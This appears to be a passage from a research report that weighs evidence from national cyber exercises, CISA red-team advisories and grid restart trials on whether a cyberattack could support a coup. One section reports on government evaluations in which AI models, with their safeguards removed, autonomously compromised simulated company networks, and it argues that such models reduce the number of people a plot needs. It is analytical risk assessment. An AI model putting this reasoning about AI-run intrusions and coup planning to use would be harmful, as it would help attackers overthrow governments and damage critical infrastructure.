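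FEMA, the emergency management agency, also holds a National Level Exercise every two years, alternating between hostile attacks and natural disasters. The 2026 edition began in April and will end in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). In its scenario, a transnational terrorist organisation has helped bring about cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, and participants have to coordinate the response to the consequences. The participants include the state of Colorado, FEMA's office for that region, federal agencies and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned electricity companies.

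This scenario begins where Cyber Storm tends to end, with the infrastructure already broken. Officials have to keep track of what is happening, share out resources and tell the public what to do. A government would face similar tasks during a seizure-day attack, although in the scenario the enemy is outside the state and nobody disputes who is president.

FEMA doesn't publish reports on the results of these exercises, so outsiders may never learn how well the participants did. Secrecy is reasonable because a candid list of what went wrong would be useful to an attacker. But it prevents outsiders from citing the exercise as evidence that the government would cope or that it would collapse. The last edition to focus on cybersecurity, in 2020, doesn't provide that evidence either, because FEMA cancelled most of it when the pandemic began.

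Following up on lessons from exercises has been a problem here as well. GAO found in 2020 that FEMA had no formal system for recording and tracking lessons and corrective actions. The department agreed, and has since set up a programme to rank the problems in after-action reports and set deadlines for fixing them. Other departments hold their own large national exercises, and no rule requires them to coordinate these with FEMA's or to combine the lessons.

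The more an exercise relies on deputies and specialists, the less it can show about how a president or cabinet would decide under pressure, which researchers have studied separately in war games. In 1998 a Senate committee complained that "few of the top officials of agencies have ever fully participated" in preparedness exercises, and Congress's response led to a series named TOPOFF, short for "top officials". After Hurricane Katrina, Congress widened the aim from senior federal officials to the whole country's response.

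### Exercises in Europe

European exercises have had similar problems, including some that arise only between countries. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, held the first Cyber Europe in November 2010, with a scenario in which internet connections between countries gradually failed. Afterwards, 55 percent of the countries were not confident that they could quickly find the right contact in another country during a real crisis, even with the directories they had.

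That figure is unusually clear for an exercise of this kind, but it is old and measures confidence rather than performance. The EU has since created EU-CyCLONe, a standing network through which national authorities jointly manage large cyber incidents. The figure also has limited relevance to a coup, in which most of the important decisions would be national. Foreign governments might matter by refusing to recognise the plotters, but for that they would need embassies and news broadcasts more than technical contacts.

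Germany came closer to the seizure-day case with LÜKEX 23, held in September 2023. LÜKEX is a series of crisis-management exercises for federal and state authorities, and the 2023 scenario was a cyberattack on the government's own ability to work. Officials had to keep the state functioning while their own systems were disrupted, whereas in most exercises they manage a disaster that has happened to someone else. They needed to know which tasks couldn't wait, who could approve them, and how to do them without the usual network. ISIDOOR, the Dutch national cyber exercise, similarly has ministries and companies practise their country's plan for a digital crisis together.

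An exercise like LÜKEX can reveal that a ministry has no paper copy of its emergency contacts, or that two offices each expect the other to brief the chancellor. It can't show how many ministries an attacker could disable in one morning, because the planners choose that number when they write the scenario. The LÜKEX scenario also involved a cyberattack rather than an attempted takeover, so officials never had to work out whether the person giving them orders had the authority to do so.

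## Locked Shields and attacks on simulated networks

In Locked Shields, which NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) runs every year from Tallinn, attackers have to break into working computers while defenders try to stop them. The exercise can therefore measure whether attackers gain access and whether services go down. In scripted exercises such as GridEx and Cyber Storm, planners assume these steps, among others, when they decide that the attack succeeds.

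### How Locked Shields works

The scenario concerns Berylia, a fictional island country in the North Atlantic whose neighbour Crimsonia attacks it online. Each blue team plays a rapid-response team sent to help Berylia (Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, 2022, *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*). Every team gets its own copy of the same network, which includes office computers and the controls of physical equipment. Most machines are virtual, but *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* (Ottis, 2024) notes that some components of the power, water, air defence, 5G and satellite systems are real devices. The red team and the organisers gather in Tallinn, while most blue teams connect from their own countries.

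Blue teams have one day to learn their network, then face two days of attacks. They have to keep services running, limit the damage, write regular situation reports, work out from digital traces what an intruder did, and respond to injects. Parts of each team's network connect to neighbouring teams' networks, so teams have to cooperate to keep power flowing between them.

The red team has much more time to prepare than the blue teams. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (2019), which covers such exercises in general, says that everyone except the blue teams takes part in a test run beforehand. The Locked Shields red team can use any type of attack, but it follows a campaign plan with objectives for set times. Ottis doesn't mention whether it also has hidden access to the networks at the start. In a smaller exercise modelled on Locked Shields, described in *Timely Feedback in Unstructured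 Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017), the five blue teams took over networks that intruders had already compromised.

During play, the red team can also ask a user simulation team, which acts as the ordinary employees who rely on the network, to do things that an attack depends on. These actions are scripted, though the rest of the attack is live, so attacks that exploit human error can go ahead on schedule. The exercise therefore doesn't show how often a real employee would make the same mistake.

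Teams earn between a quarter and a third of their score for non-technical work, which includes answering questions from the media, analysing legal problems and reporting to their superiors. The 2026 edition also covered strategic communications and decision-making at national level. This work is useful practice for the sixth step, in which attackers try to stop institutions from deciding and communicating. But the teams' own telephones and email are outside the cyber range, so the red team can't stop the players from talking to each other.

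CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports that the 2026 exercise involved more than 4,000 people from 41 nations, in 16 teams, facing about 8,000 attacks. The targets included power grids, 5G networks, satellites and battle management systems, and the organisers added an election system for the first time. Industry and academic partners helped to integrate AI "across key components of the exercise", but the announcement does not specify whether the AI was used for attack, defence or something else. Kovacs (2026), in *Locked Shields 2026*, reports that at the close of the exercise CCDCOE's director Tõnis Saar stressed the need to turn lessons into real readiness as AI changes both attack and defence.

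### Why defenders cause much of the downtime

Each blue team starts with a budget of points and loses some whenever a service fails. Software checks the services at regular intervals. Members of the user simulation team also try them by hand and open a ticket if something doesn't work, and the blue team keeps losing points until it fixes the problem. Without the manual checks, a team could set up a dummy service that passes the automated ones but is no use to anyone. The red team scores separately for stealing data or altering it, for example by defacing a website.

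Keeping services up is worth as many points as resisting attacks. The organisers chose this balance because teams might otherwise protect their systems by taking them offline. The rules also forbid disconnecting from the network. Even so, Mäses and colleagues report that defenders' own overly protective measures usually cause the lost uptime.

This finding is more relevant to a seizure-day attack than the number of attacks is. A bank that suspects an intruder may shut down its own payment system, so plotters who wanted to stop payments might achieve the fourth step, turning intrusion into loss of service, without breaking anything, just by letting themselves be noticed. This kind of outage is also easier to end, because the bank still controls its equipment and can choose to run a compromised system rather than none.

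But the finding doesn't show what share of real outages defenders would cause. The red team usually targets data first and leaves attacks on availability until the final stages, so for most of the exercise only the defenders are likely to interrupt a service. A group trying to seize power would have little reason to follow that order.

The exercise is also a poor guide to how long an outage would last. A team can reset a machine to an earlier state for a penalty, but a real organisation may have to find a clean backup, rebuild the system and check that the intruder has gone. Restoring a system also doesn't repair physical equipment damaged in an attack.

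### What the organisers publish

Kovacs lists the three highest-scoring teams of 2026 in no particular order and without their scores: France and Sweden; Latvia and Singapore; and Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland. Neither Kovacs's article nor CCDCOE's announcement mentions how many of the 8,000 attacks succeeded, how quickly the teams noticed them or how long services were down.

The figure of 8,000 attacks is hard to interpret without a success rate. Spread evenly, it comes to 500 attacks per team, and a team that blocked 490 of them could still have lost its power grid to one of the other ten. The total also depends heavily on what the organisers count as one attack. Ottis gives the same round total for 2024, when there were 18 teams.

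Individual placings sometimes become public. Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, reported that a German-Dutch team came tenth overall in 2015 and third in the forensic challenge. But a placing only ranks a team against the others, so it doesn't show how much the team kept running.

Research based on the exercise has mostly dealt with scoring and teaching. *Improving and Measuring Learning at Cyber Defence Exercises*, a thesis that took measurements at Locked Shields, observes that evidence of learning from such exercises is often anecdotal. Mäses and colleagues couldn't test participants before and after, partly because they had limited access to the teams, so it isn't clear how much the defenders improve.

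Max Smeets and Brita Achberger write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises* that one purpose of such exercises is to signal to other countries that a military can fight in cyberspace, which is difficult to do by other means. That may help explain why the organisers celebrate winners and don't publish failures, since a government that sends a team to demonstrate its strength won't want a list of the services it lost made public. The exercises also produce useful data, because organisers can record what happens on a virtual network much more easily than in a field exercise. CCDCOE could therefore probably calculate success rates and detection times from its own logs. Locked Shields is unclassified, and Ottis describes academic access as limited but possible.

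Early editions gave extra points for cooperation between teams, but Smeets and Achberger report that the organisers struggled to measure it meaningfully or to reconcile it with a competition. This is unfortunate, because the links between neighbouring networks are the part of Locked Shields most like a cascading failure. If one team's mistake cut off another team's power, the logs would contain a measured example of failure spreading between organisations.

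### From a range to a country

Even if CCDCOE published a success rate, it couldn't be applied directly to a real country, because some conditions on the range make attacks easier than they would be in reality and others make them harder.

Several features of the exercise favour the attackers. The red team has practised on the network, while the defenders have had only a day with it. Engineers at a real utility have often worked with the same equipment for years, and know which alarms are routine and which switches they can operate by hand. The attacks also come very quickly. If play lasts ten hours a day, 500 attacks over two days come to one every two or three minutes.

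Others favour the defenders, who know the date of the attack and have set aside everything else. A real attack could come on a public holiday, when the one person who understands the control system is away. One participant told RIPE Labs that team members had been able to test their plans, installations and scripts before the start. The 2024 exercise also had over 4,000 people for about 5,000 virtual and physical devices. Even after subtracting the organisers and the red team, that must leave far more specialists per machine than a hospital or a water company has.

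Smeets and Achberger point out that these exercises rarely last more than a few days, while in real operations months can pass between an intruder's first access and any damage. Plotters could use those months to get in slowly and quietly, but defenders would have the same months to find them, and the plotters would have to stay hidden in every target until the chosen day. Locked Shields hardly tests whether attackers can stay hidden that long, because everyone knows when the attacks will begin.

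The 16 networks are also copies of one another, so taking down the power supply in 12 of them would not show that one group could disable 12 different institutions at once. The red team has to work out an attack only once and can then repeat it, so the result would be closer to a common-mode failure. The electricity company, the central bank and the interior ministry of a real country have different networks, and an attacker would have to study each of them. The scoring also depends on every team facing a comparable attack, so the red team has to spread its effort evenly, whereas real attackers would concentrate on the weakest targets or on the few that matter most to them.

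Each copy of the network contains several kinds of infrastructure, so a red team that disabled power, 5G and air defence in one copy would have shown some ability to attack different kinds of systems. But a single blue team defends all of them, and its members can share what they find. In a real country, different organisations defend these systems, and in Cyber Storm such organisations had trouble seeing that their incidents were connected. In this respect, Locked Shields probably makes the attackers' task harder than it would be in a real attack.

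### AI models as attackers

An attacker who has to study fifty different networks needs many skilled people, or AI that can do their work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how much of this work they can do by having them attack a simulated network without human help.

The AI Security Institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Its designers left a route for the attacker to find, and the goal is to steal data from an internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. The institute reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

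The newer range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the range in every completed run.

| Range | Model | Complete successes |
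|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for the later version of Mythos come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The institute said that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

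Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

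The conditions were generous to the models in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The institute tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.
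- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

The last condition can make an attack harder as well as easier, since a smaller network has fewer ways in. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. The institute believes the models can probably do more than it observed.

Because of the setup error, Zero Energy is weak evidence about getting into a network from outside, but strong evidence about what can happen once attackers are inside. The institute plans to test entry and what follows it separately in the next version. The error matters less for a plot by insiders, who may already have access to some of the targets.

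### What AI changes about the labour an attack needs

GovAI concluded that attackers on the US grid are limited by their capacity to combine many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. Zero Energy suggests that AI has eased part of that limit, because a model has now worked unaided through a hardened company network, which used to take skilled people. At the median cost of about $168 per run, fifty runs would cost about $8,400, and they could all run at the same time.

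Needing fewer people may matter more than spending less money. Everyone recruited to a plot can refuse, make a mistake or report it, so five people with capable AI might keep a secret that two hundred specialists could not. This supports Forethought's concern about insiders with exclusive access to advanced models. The argument applies less to outsiders, who would have to get past a model's safeguards or find another model. OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users, whom it monitors.

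Models with downloadable weights are another possibility, because users can remove their safeguards. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at cyber tasks. It has since measured a smaller gap, but warns that this gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability. Less capable models are already useful to criminals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because capable open models are cheap (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

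Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably compromise Zero Energy. If its true success rate were 78 percent, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty. But all twelve runs were against the same network, so they don't show how many other networks it could compromise. If a third of companies had a protection that always stopped the model, but Zero Energy didn't, the result would still have been twelve out of twelve. The sixteen copies in Locked Shields have the same limitation.

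OpenAI defines a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. The second is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems. Zero Energy is evidence for the first ability. The second is closer to what a seizure-day attack would need, especially if one of the flaws were in a product that many institutions use.

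Some evidence on that second ability comes from real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the "Elite" ones. So AI is getting better at finding the kind of flaw that could cause a common-mode failure, but its performance against the particular products that run a country's grid or payment system is unknown.

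Compromising an office network is also different from stopping a service. Cooling Tower, the institute's simulated industrial system, comes closest to testing whether AI can stop one. CyberScoop reports that the first version of Mythos failed there during the part of the attack on ordinary computers, so the result says little about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which suggests that AI can sometimes attack industrial controls successfully. But a real plant has operators who can take over by hand, and its equipment may behave differently from the simulation.

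The absence of active defenders is probably the most important gap. If AI agents broke into fifty institutions a month before the chosen day, and each intrusion had an independent 5 percent chance of being discovered in that time, the chance that all fifty would stay hidden is only about 8 percent. One discovery wouldn't necessarily ruin the plan, because the victim might treat it as an ordinary crime and tell nobody. But if copies of the same model carried out all fifty intrusions, they might well leave similar traces, and investigators who understood one intrusion would know what to look for in the other forty-nine.

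## Red-team tests of working networks

Unlike the defenders in Locked Shields, most staff at an organisation undergoing a red-team test don't know that anyone is trying to break in. Only a few employees, called trusted agents, know about the test. They agree on the targets with the red team, and if a colleague finds something alarming, they can confirm that it is part of the test.

The red team has to find its own way into the network, and some of its attempts fail. The security staff who might detect it have their usual backlog of alarms and may ignore one that the red team triggers. CISA runs such tests for US federal agencies and infrastructure companies, and occasionally publishes an account without naming the organisation.

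### One red team, two organisations

On 25 August 2026 CISA published an advisory on two tests it had run at the same time, one at a government services body and one at a water operator. *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, describes the methods as nearly identical, so the results probably differed mainly because the defenders were different.

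| | Government services body | Water operator |
|---|---|---|
| First computers entered | Four, none of which the security team isolated | Three, which the security team isolated in 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
| How the test continued | The red team used the access it had won | Trusted agents gave the red team a computer to continue from |
| Control of accounts across the office network | Yes | Yes, from the access it was given |
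| Sensitive business systems | Reached all that it targeted | Reached |
| Cloud systems | Reached, including staff email | Reached, including every employee's email |

*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) and *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) are almost opposite headlines for the same tests. The second row of the table shows why both are defensible. After the water operator's staff isolated the first three computers, the red team tried again with help from employees who knew about the test, and the defenders stopped that attempt too. CISA then switched to an "assume breach" model, in which trusted agents gave the team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed it. The team's control of the network came from this later access (Expert Insights, *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC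 Maturity*).

In the water operator's test, defenders contained the original intrusion within 20 minutes, which is the relevant result for an attack by outsiders. The test also showed that an attacker who had got past them unnoticed could have taken over the office network. This second result is more relevant to the insiders Forethought worries about, since a plotter with a legitimate account starts roughly where the trusted agents put the red team.

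Even with that help, the team didn't get into the network that controls the water operator's equipment. It reached a gateway computer on the way there, but its software couldn't run because the gateway had no outbound internet connection, and the defenders isolated the machine. Paganini notes that the route was still there, so an attacker who had anticipated the restriction might have got further.

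CISA mostly blames the government body's failure on how it organised its security work. Its tools raised low- and medium-rated alerts about the intrusion, but staff were also receiving thousands of false alarms, many rated higher. They looked at some of the genuine alerts, couldn't work out who owned the affected system or what it was for, and marked them as false. The organisation had several security teams that used different tools and couldn't see each other's alerts. Analysts had no written procedure for escalating a doubtful case, so they waited. The red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion. Nobody had, and the organisation learned of it only when CISA told it afterwards.

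WaterISAC attributes the water operator's success to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, not to a bigger budget. Attackers would struggle to judge either from outside, because it is easier to find out which security products a ministry has bought than whether its night shift is allowed to disconnect a computer. Once inside, though, they may be able to read the defenders' messages, as the red team did, and abandon any target whose staff seem alert.

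Both organisations had also failed to enable a particular Microsoft access control for cloud applications, and the red team used this gap to read email across both. Two cases can't establish how common the gap is. But ministries, banks and utilities all use office software from a few suppliers, so a shared weakness there could affect institutions whose specialised equipment has nothing in common. At the water operator, the application the team took over also had permission to send email from every user's account. On the day of a coup, a false order from a minister's real account might cause more confusion than an outage, because officials would have less reason to suspect an attack.

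### How long intruders went unnoticed

In early 2023 CISA began a no-notice test of a large civilian federal agency. Five months later the agency's security staff didn't appear to be investigating, so the red team told them it was there.

The defenders had had several chances to notice the intrusion. A fault in one of the red team's tools produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon without raising an alarm. Security software quarantined several other tools, but checking its alerts wasn't always part of the daily routine. Some system administrators became suspicious and investigated for weeks without the security team's knowledge. The red team watched them work and moved its software elsewhere. After reaching its main objectives, the red team switched to a wider and often cruder set of tools to attract attention.

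The agency kept its logs for only 60 to 90 days, so records of the first weeks of the test may already have been deleted by the time CISA revealed itself. After a real attack, staff who can't reconstruct how an intruder got in will find it hard to be sure the intruder has left.

The test also produced evidence about how an attack can spread between institutions. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely test such routes, partly because different organisations own the networks and have legal agreements to respect. The agency's network had trusted connections to other federal organisations. The red team used one of these to obtain login details from a partner, then used those details to get into a computer at a second partner. A group that wanted to reach ten departments might therefore not need ten separate break-ins. But moving around inside a single organisation can also be hard. The red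 team completely controlled one part of the agency's network and still couldn't get into the main office network, so it had to find a second way in.

In 2022, CISA tested another organisation, whose security it considered mature. According to CISA (2023), the organisation never detected the red team, even when the team deliberately tried to trigger a response. An extra identity check still kept the team out of one sensitive system, and the test ended before the team could carry out its plan for reaching a second.

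CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month test of an infrastructure organisation whose result is harder to classify. The red team's first attempt failed because of a protection it hadn't known about. It then found a weakness that real attackers could easily have used, so CISA reported it to the organisation straight away. The warning prompted the defenders to start looking. They declared an incident a week after they began work on the problem, and over several weeks they removed the red team from all but four machines. The red team and the trusted agents then agreed that the defenders would stop blocking and only observe, so that the test could continue. The defenders might have found nothing without the warning, but they might also have removed the team completely if they had been allowed to keep blocking it. The team stayed unnoticed throughout in another part of the network,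 where the older machines had no monitoring software.

CISA says in the same advisory that its red teams often gain access to the system that manages an organisation's accounts, and that few defenders can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively. That suggests the water operator did better than most of the organisations CISA tests. Of the five organisations in these four advisories, three didn't detect the red team before CISA revealed itself or the test ended, one found it after a tip, and one detected it unaided within minutes.

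People notice visible damage much sooner than a hidden intruder. Near the end of the three-month test, the team ran fake ransomware, which encrypted nothing, on nine employees' computers. Five employees probably restarted their machines, and one kept closing the program and carried on working. Only two reported it, but from those reports the security staff identified every affected computer. So an organisation can miss an intruder for months and still find the affected machines soon after the attack becomes visible. The damage is done by then, but knowing which machines are affected can help staff start repairs in the right place.

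### Eligible Receiver 97

The US military's Eligible Receiver exercise of June 1997 is the most famous red-team test of a government, and its targets were ones plotters would particularly want. A National Security Agency red team attacked the military's own networks without warning their defenders. According to a declassified Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing, the targets included the Pacific, Space, Transportation and Special Operations commands and the Defense Logistics Agency, and all the attacks used commonly available tools. The team got into the National Military Command Center on the first day, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan's account, as reported in SC Media's *Book ‘Dark Territory’ chronicles how NSA hacked DoD command-control systems*.

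Records published by the National Security Archive list the effects as denied service, changed and removed data, interrupted email and disrupted telephone service. They also record that the military had little ability to detect or assess cyberattacks, and no structure for coordinating its defence. Interrupted email and telephones at a military command would be directly relevant to the sixth step, which is to stop institutions from deciding and communicating. But the list doesn't include how many people each interruption affected or how long it lasted, and a commander who lost email for only ten minutes could still object to a coup.

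The attacks on civilian services were only simulated. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* describes the attack on power grids and 911 emergency systems in eight US cities as a tabletop game, which the organisers used to create some of the exercise's events. After further documents were released, the National Security Archive (2018) reported that the wider exercise also included mock terrorist attacks, hostage seizures and special operations raids. Eligible Receiver therefore measured the red team's access to military computers, but not whether anyone could cut off a city's electricity or stop it from answering emergency calls.

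Later accounts have blurred this distinction. E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* reports that the attackers "cracked critical infrastructure systems", and quotes John Hamre, then deputy defence secretary, calling America's infrastructure "wide open to disruption". Hamre may have been right, but the tabletop game is not evidence that he was.

The exercise also raised a legal question. Major General Byron wrote in *Observation Report* that it isn't easy to tell when a series of crimes has become a concerted attack on the country, which helps determine whether the police or the military should take charge. Byron added that the administration would need to work with Congress to avoid appearing to break the rules on using soldiers for law enforcement. In a foreign attack, the danger is that the military gets involved too late, but if generals are plotting a coup, the ambiguity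 gives them an argument for taking over civilian functions. Forethought's scenario of a secret attack by a head of state involves a similar pretext.

The results of Eligible Receiver 97 are almost thirty years old, and the US military has since created a command for cyber operations. The National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021) reports that in 1997 the defence department's technical staff was shrinking while the networks it had to protect were growing in importance. The ease of the intrusions is therefore poor evidence about military networks today. The exercise is more useful today as a test of several commands at once, since CISA's published assessments each cover a single organisation.

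### Access without loss of service

CISA's red teams count reaching a sensitive system as a success. They don't destroy anything, and they usually demonstrate their access without interrupting the system. This is the only responsible way to test a working utility, but it leaves the fourth step, turning intrusion into loss of service, mostly untested.

The three-month assessment shows how large the gap can be. After taking over much of the office network, the red team reached a screen that operators use to monitor their equipment. It had little time left and did nothing further with the screen. It found no way to compromise the equipment and no route to the separate network where the equipment was. It could alter the equipment data that fed the organisation's monitoring dashboards. False readings could lead operators into a bad decision, but someone would still have to make it, and staff at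 the site might notice that the readings were wrong.

An attacker with network access may be able to interrupt a government office's services more easily than a utility's. Water can keep flowing while the billing department's computers are down, but a department that pays benefits or issues permits does much of its work on the office network. An attacker who controlled every account on that network might be able to lock out all the staff at once. The access gained at the government services body is therefore more worrying than the same access would be at a water company, but it doesn't show how much work the staff could have continued by telephone or on paper.

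Defenders' response to an intrusion can also interrupt service. During the three-month test, defenders discovered that the red team had got into a server used to manage many others. CISA says that in a real attack they would have had to shut it down, causing downtime for hundreds of systems, including sensitive ones. Defenders in Locked Shields caused similar downtime on a cyber range. Staff on a working network have a stronger reason to hesitate before shutting systems down, because doing so would affect customers.

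Attacks on American water systems in July 2026 provide a check from outside the exercises. *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a coordinated intrusion knocked out industrial controllers at more than 30 systems in Minnesota. The attackers therefore caused damage at dozens of working institutions, which red teams aren't allowed to attempt. *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that more than 100 internet-exposed systems were targeted that month, across at least 12 states, and that CISA assessed that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

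This is fairly strong evidence that losing a controller doesn't necessarily mean losing the service. Stored water and manual operation can give a utility time to make repairs, although they may not have been decisive in every case. It is also evidence that attackers can handle more than one target at a time. Many of the affected systems had the same kind of exposed hardware, so a single approach could work repeatedly. A group might find it much harder to do the same to a grid control centre, a bank and a ministry in one morning.

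### Who gets tested, and under what rules

Most of these organisations asked CISA to test them, which makes them unrepresentative in a way that is hard to correct. An organisation that invites a red team may take security more seriously than most, or it may already suspect that something is wrong. CISA can test federal agencies without their permission, so the 2023 test avoids this problem, but one agency can't represent the whole government.

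Publication is also selective. Starks reports that CISA has released few such accounts since the first in 2023. The agency presumably chooses the cases with the most useful lessons, and a test in which the red team never got in would give it little to describe. So the team's success against all five organisations doesn't mean that it gets into every organisation it tests.

The rules of a red-team test can make an attack look harder or easier than it would be for real plotters. CISA's red team has a deadline, has to report dangerous flaws, and wouldn't normally bribe or threaten an employee, whereas plotters could use all the time they had and recruit someone inside. But plotters risk prison if they are caught, so they might move more slowly, or give up an opportunity that a red team would take because it risks losing only part of a test.

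### When one defender is awake

A plan that required both the government body and the water operator to stay unaware until a chosen day would have failed within minutes, when the water operator noticed, even though the government body never did. The more targets a plan needs to keep unaware, the more its success depends on the best defenders among them, which an average success rate would not show.

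Plotters with a choice of targets are in a better position. If they need any 20 of several hundred water companies, they can abandon the alert ones and keep their access to the rest. This works less well against the institutions that matter most in a coup, because there may be only one interior ministry and one military headquarters. If either is well defended, plotters can't switch to a weaker substitute.

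An alert defender also doesn't protect the other targets unless it warns them and they act. The water operator's staff investigated, wiped and rebuilt the affected computers, and returned them to their users. A real company might stop there, without warning the other targets. Even a warning might have done little for the government body, whose analysts had already dismissed genuine alerts about their own network.

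Plotters could try to avoid early discovery by waiting until the day of the attack to break into the best-defended targets. The published tests suggest that this would usually be too late. In the three-month assessment, the red team took about two weeks from first access to gain control of the main Windows accounts. AI could shorten this considerably, but even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took about five hours, with nobody trying to stop it. By comparison, the water operator's staff isolated the last of the three computers after 20 minutes.

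## Measured recovery in grid trials and real outages

An attack that gets past the defenders helps plotters only while the service stays down. The exercises described so far reveal little about how long that would be, because planners wrote most of the outage times and Locked Shields teams could reset a broken machine for a penalty. GridEx has deliberately avoided blackstart, the restart of a dead grid. E&E News' *DOE to vet grid's ability to reboot after a cyberattack* quotes NERC's explanation that testing it would "limit the ability of all participants to remain fully engaged". Engineers have tested blackstart on a small live grid off the coast of New York.

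### The Plum Island trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called RADICS from the mid-2010s to 2020 that developed tools for restarting a grid while attackers are still inside the computers that control it. The goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*, but that figure is a target rather than a result.

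The test grid stood on Plum Island, a government-owned island where engineers could run part of the electricity network in isolation. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes miniature substations built from equipment that North American utilities commonly use. Sobczak's *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* (2018) reports that live 13.2-kilovolt lines ran across the island. A vendor's case study, *DARPA strengthens electrical grid cyberattack detection and recovery with Red Balloon Security*, gives the size as 17 substations and three generators. To restart the grid, operators had to build a "cranking path" by starting a small generator and using it to energise one substation after another until the power reached the next utility.

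DARPA held seven trials, the first two in laboratories. The fourth, in November 2018, is the best documented because the agency invited reporters to watch. In its scenario the power had already been off for a month, so the backup batteries at power stations and substations were flat. Operators from real utilities ran two fictional companies, Utility A and Utility B. Researchers helped the operators with experimental tools, and a red team attacked both companies. Utility B also had an order from the energy secretary to keep one building supplied whatever else happened. The organisers put fan-driven inflatable figures on the building, a derelict laboratory, so that everyone could see whether it had power.

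Utility B first got electricity to the building by sending workers out to operate switches by hand, because it couldn't trust its computers. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) describes what went wrong over the seven days. The researchers spent one day pursuing a suspected attack that turned out to be a harmless oddity in the grid. Rain grounded a balloon that was supposed to detect which lines were live. When a tool needed attention, its makers had to wait an hour or two for the ferry. On the sixth day the red team knocked out one of the utilities, and the operators had to bring power to the building from the other, substation by substation, which they did by the end of the seventh day.

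This result doesn't mean that a restart under attack takes seven days. The programme's manager, Walter Weiss, told reporters that the red team made its attacks harder whenever the defenders did too well, and that it had prepared about ten days of attacks for a seven-day exercise. Defense One concluded that the operators were "nearly foreordained" to succeed by a narrow margin. Adjusting the difficulty was a good way to find the limits of the tools, as the organisers wanted, but it made the finishing time nearly scripted.

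The wasted day is better evidence because nobody planned it. It used up a seventh of the exercise without any action by the attackers. Defenders in Locked Shields similarly lost uptime to their own caution. Crews who know an intruder may be present will check things they would normally ignore, which would probably slow them down in a real attack too.

Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid* describes other setbacks in the Plum Island trials. The attackers sent operators false readings, and once dimmed a device's screen, so crews wasted time on equipment they thought was dead. During one trial the defenders restored the whole test grid, but it collapsed moments later. Brian Lynn, a trainer at PJM, the largest US grid operator, compared the work to repairing hurricane damage with the hurricane still overhead. The defenders learned to clean each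 substation of malicious software before connecting it to the rest.

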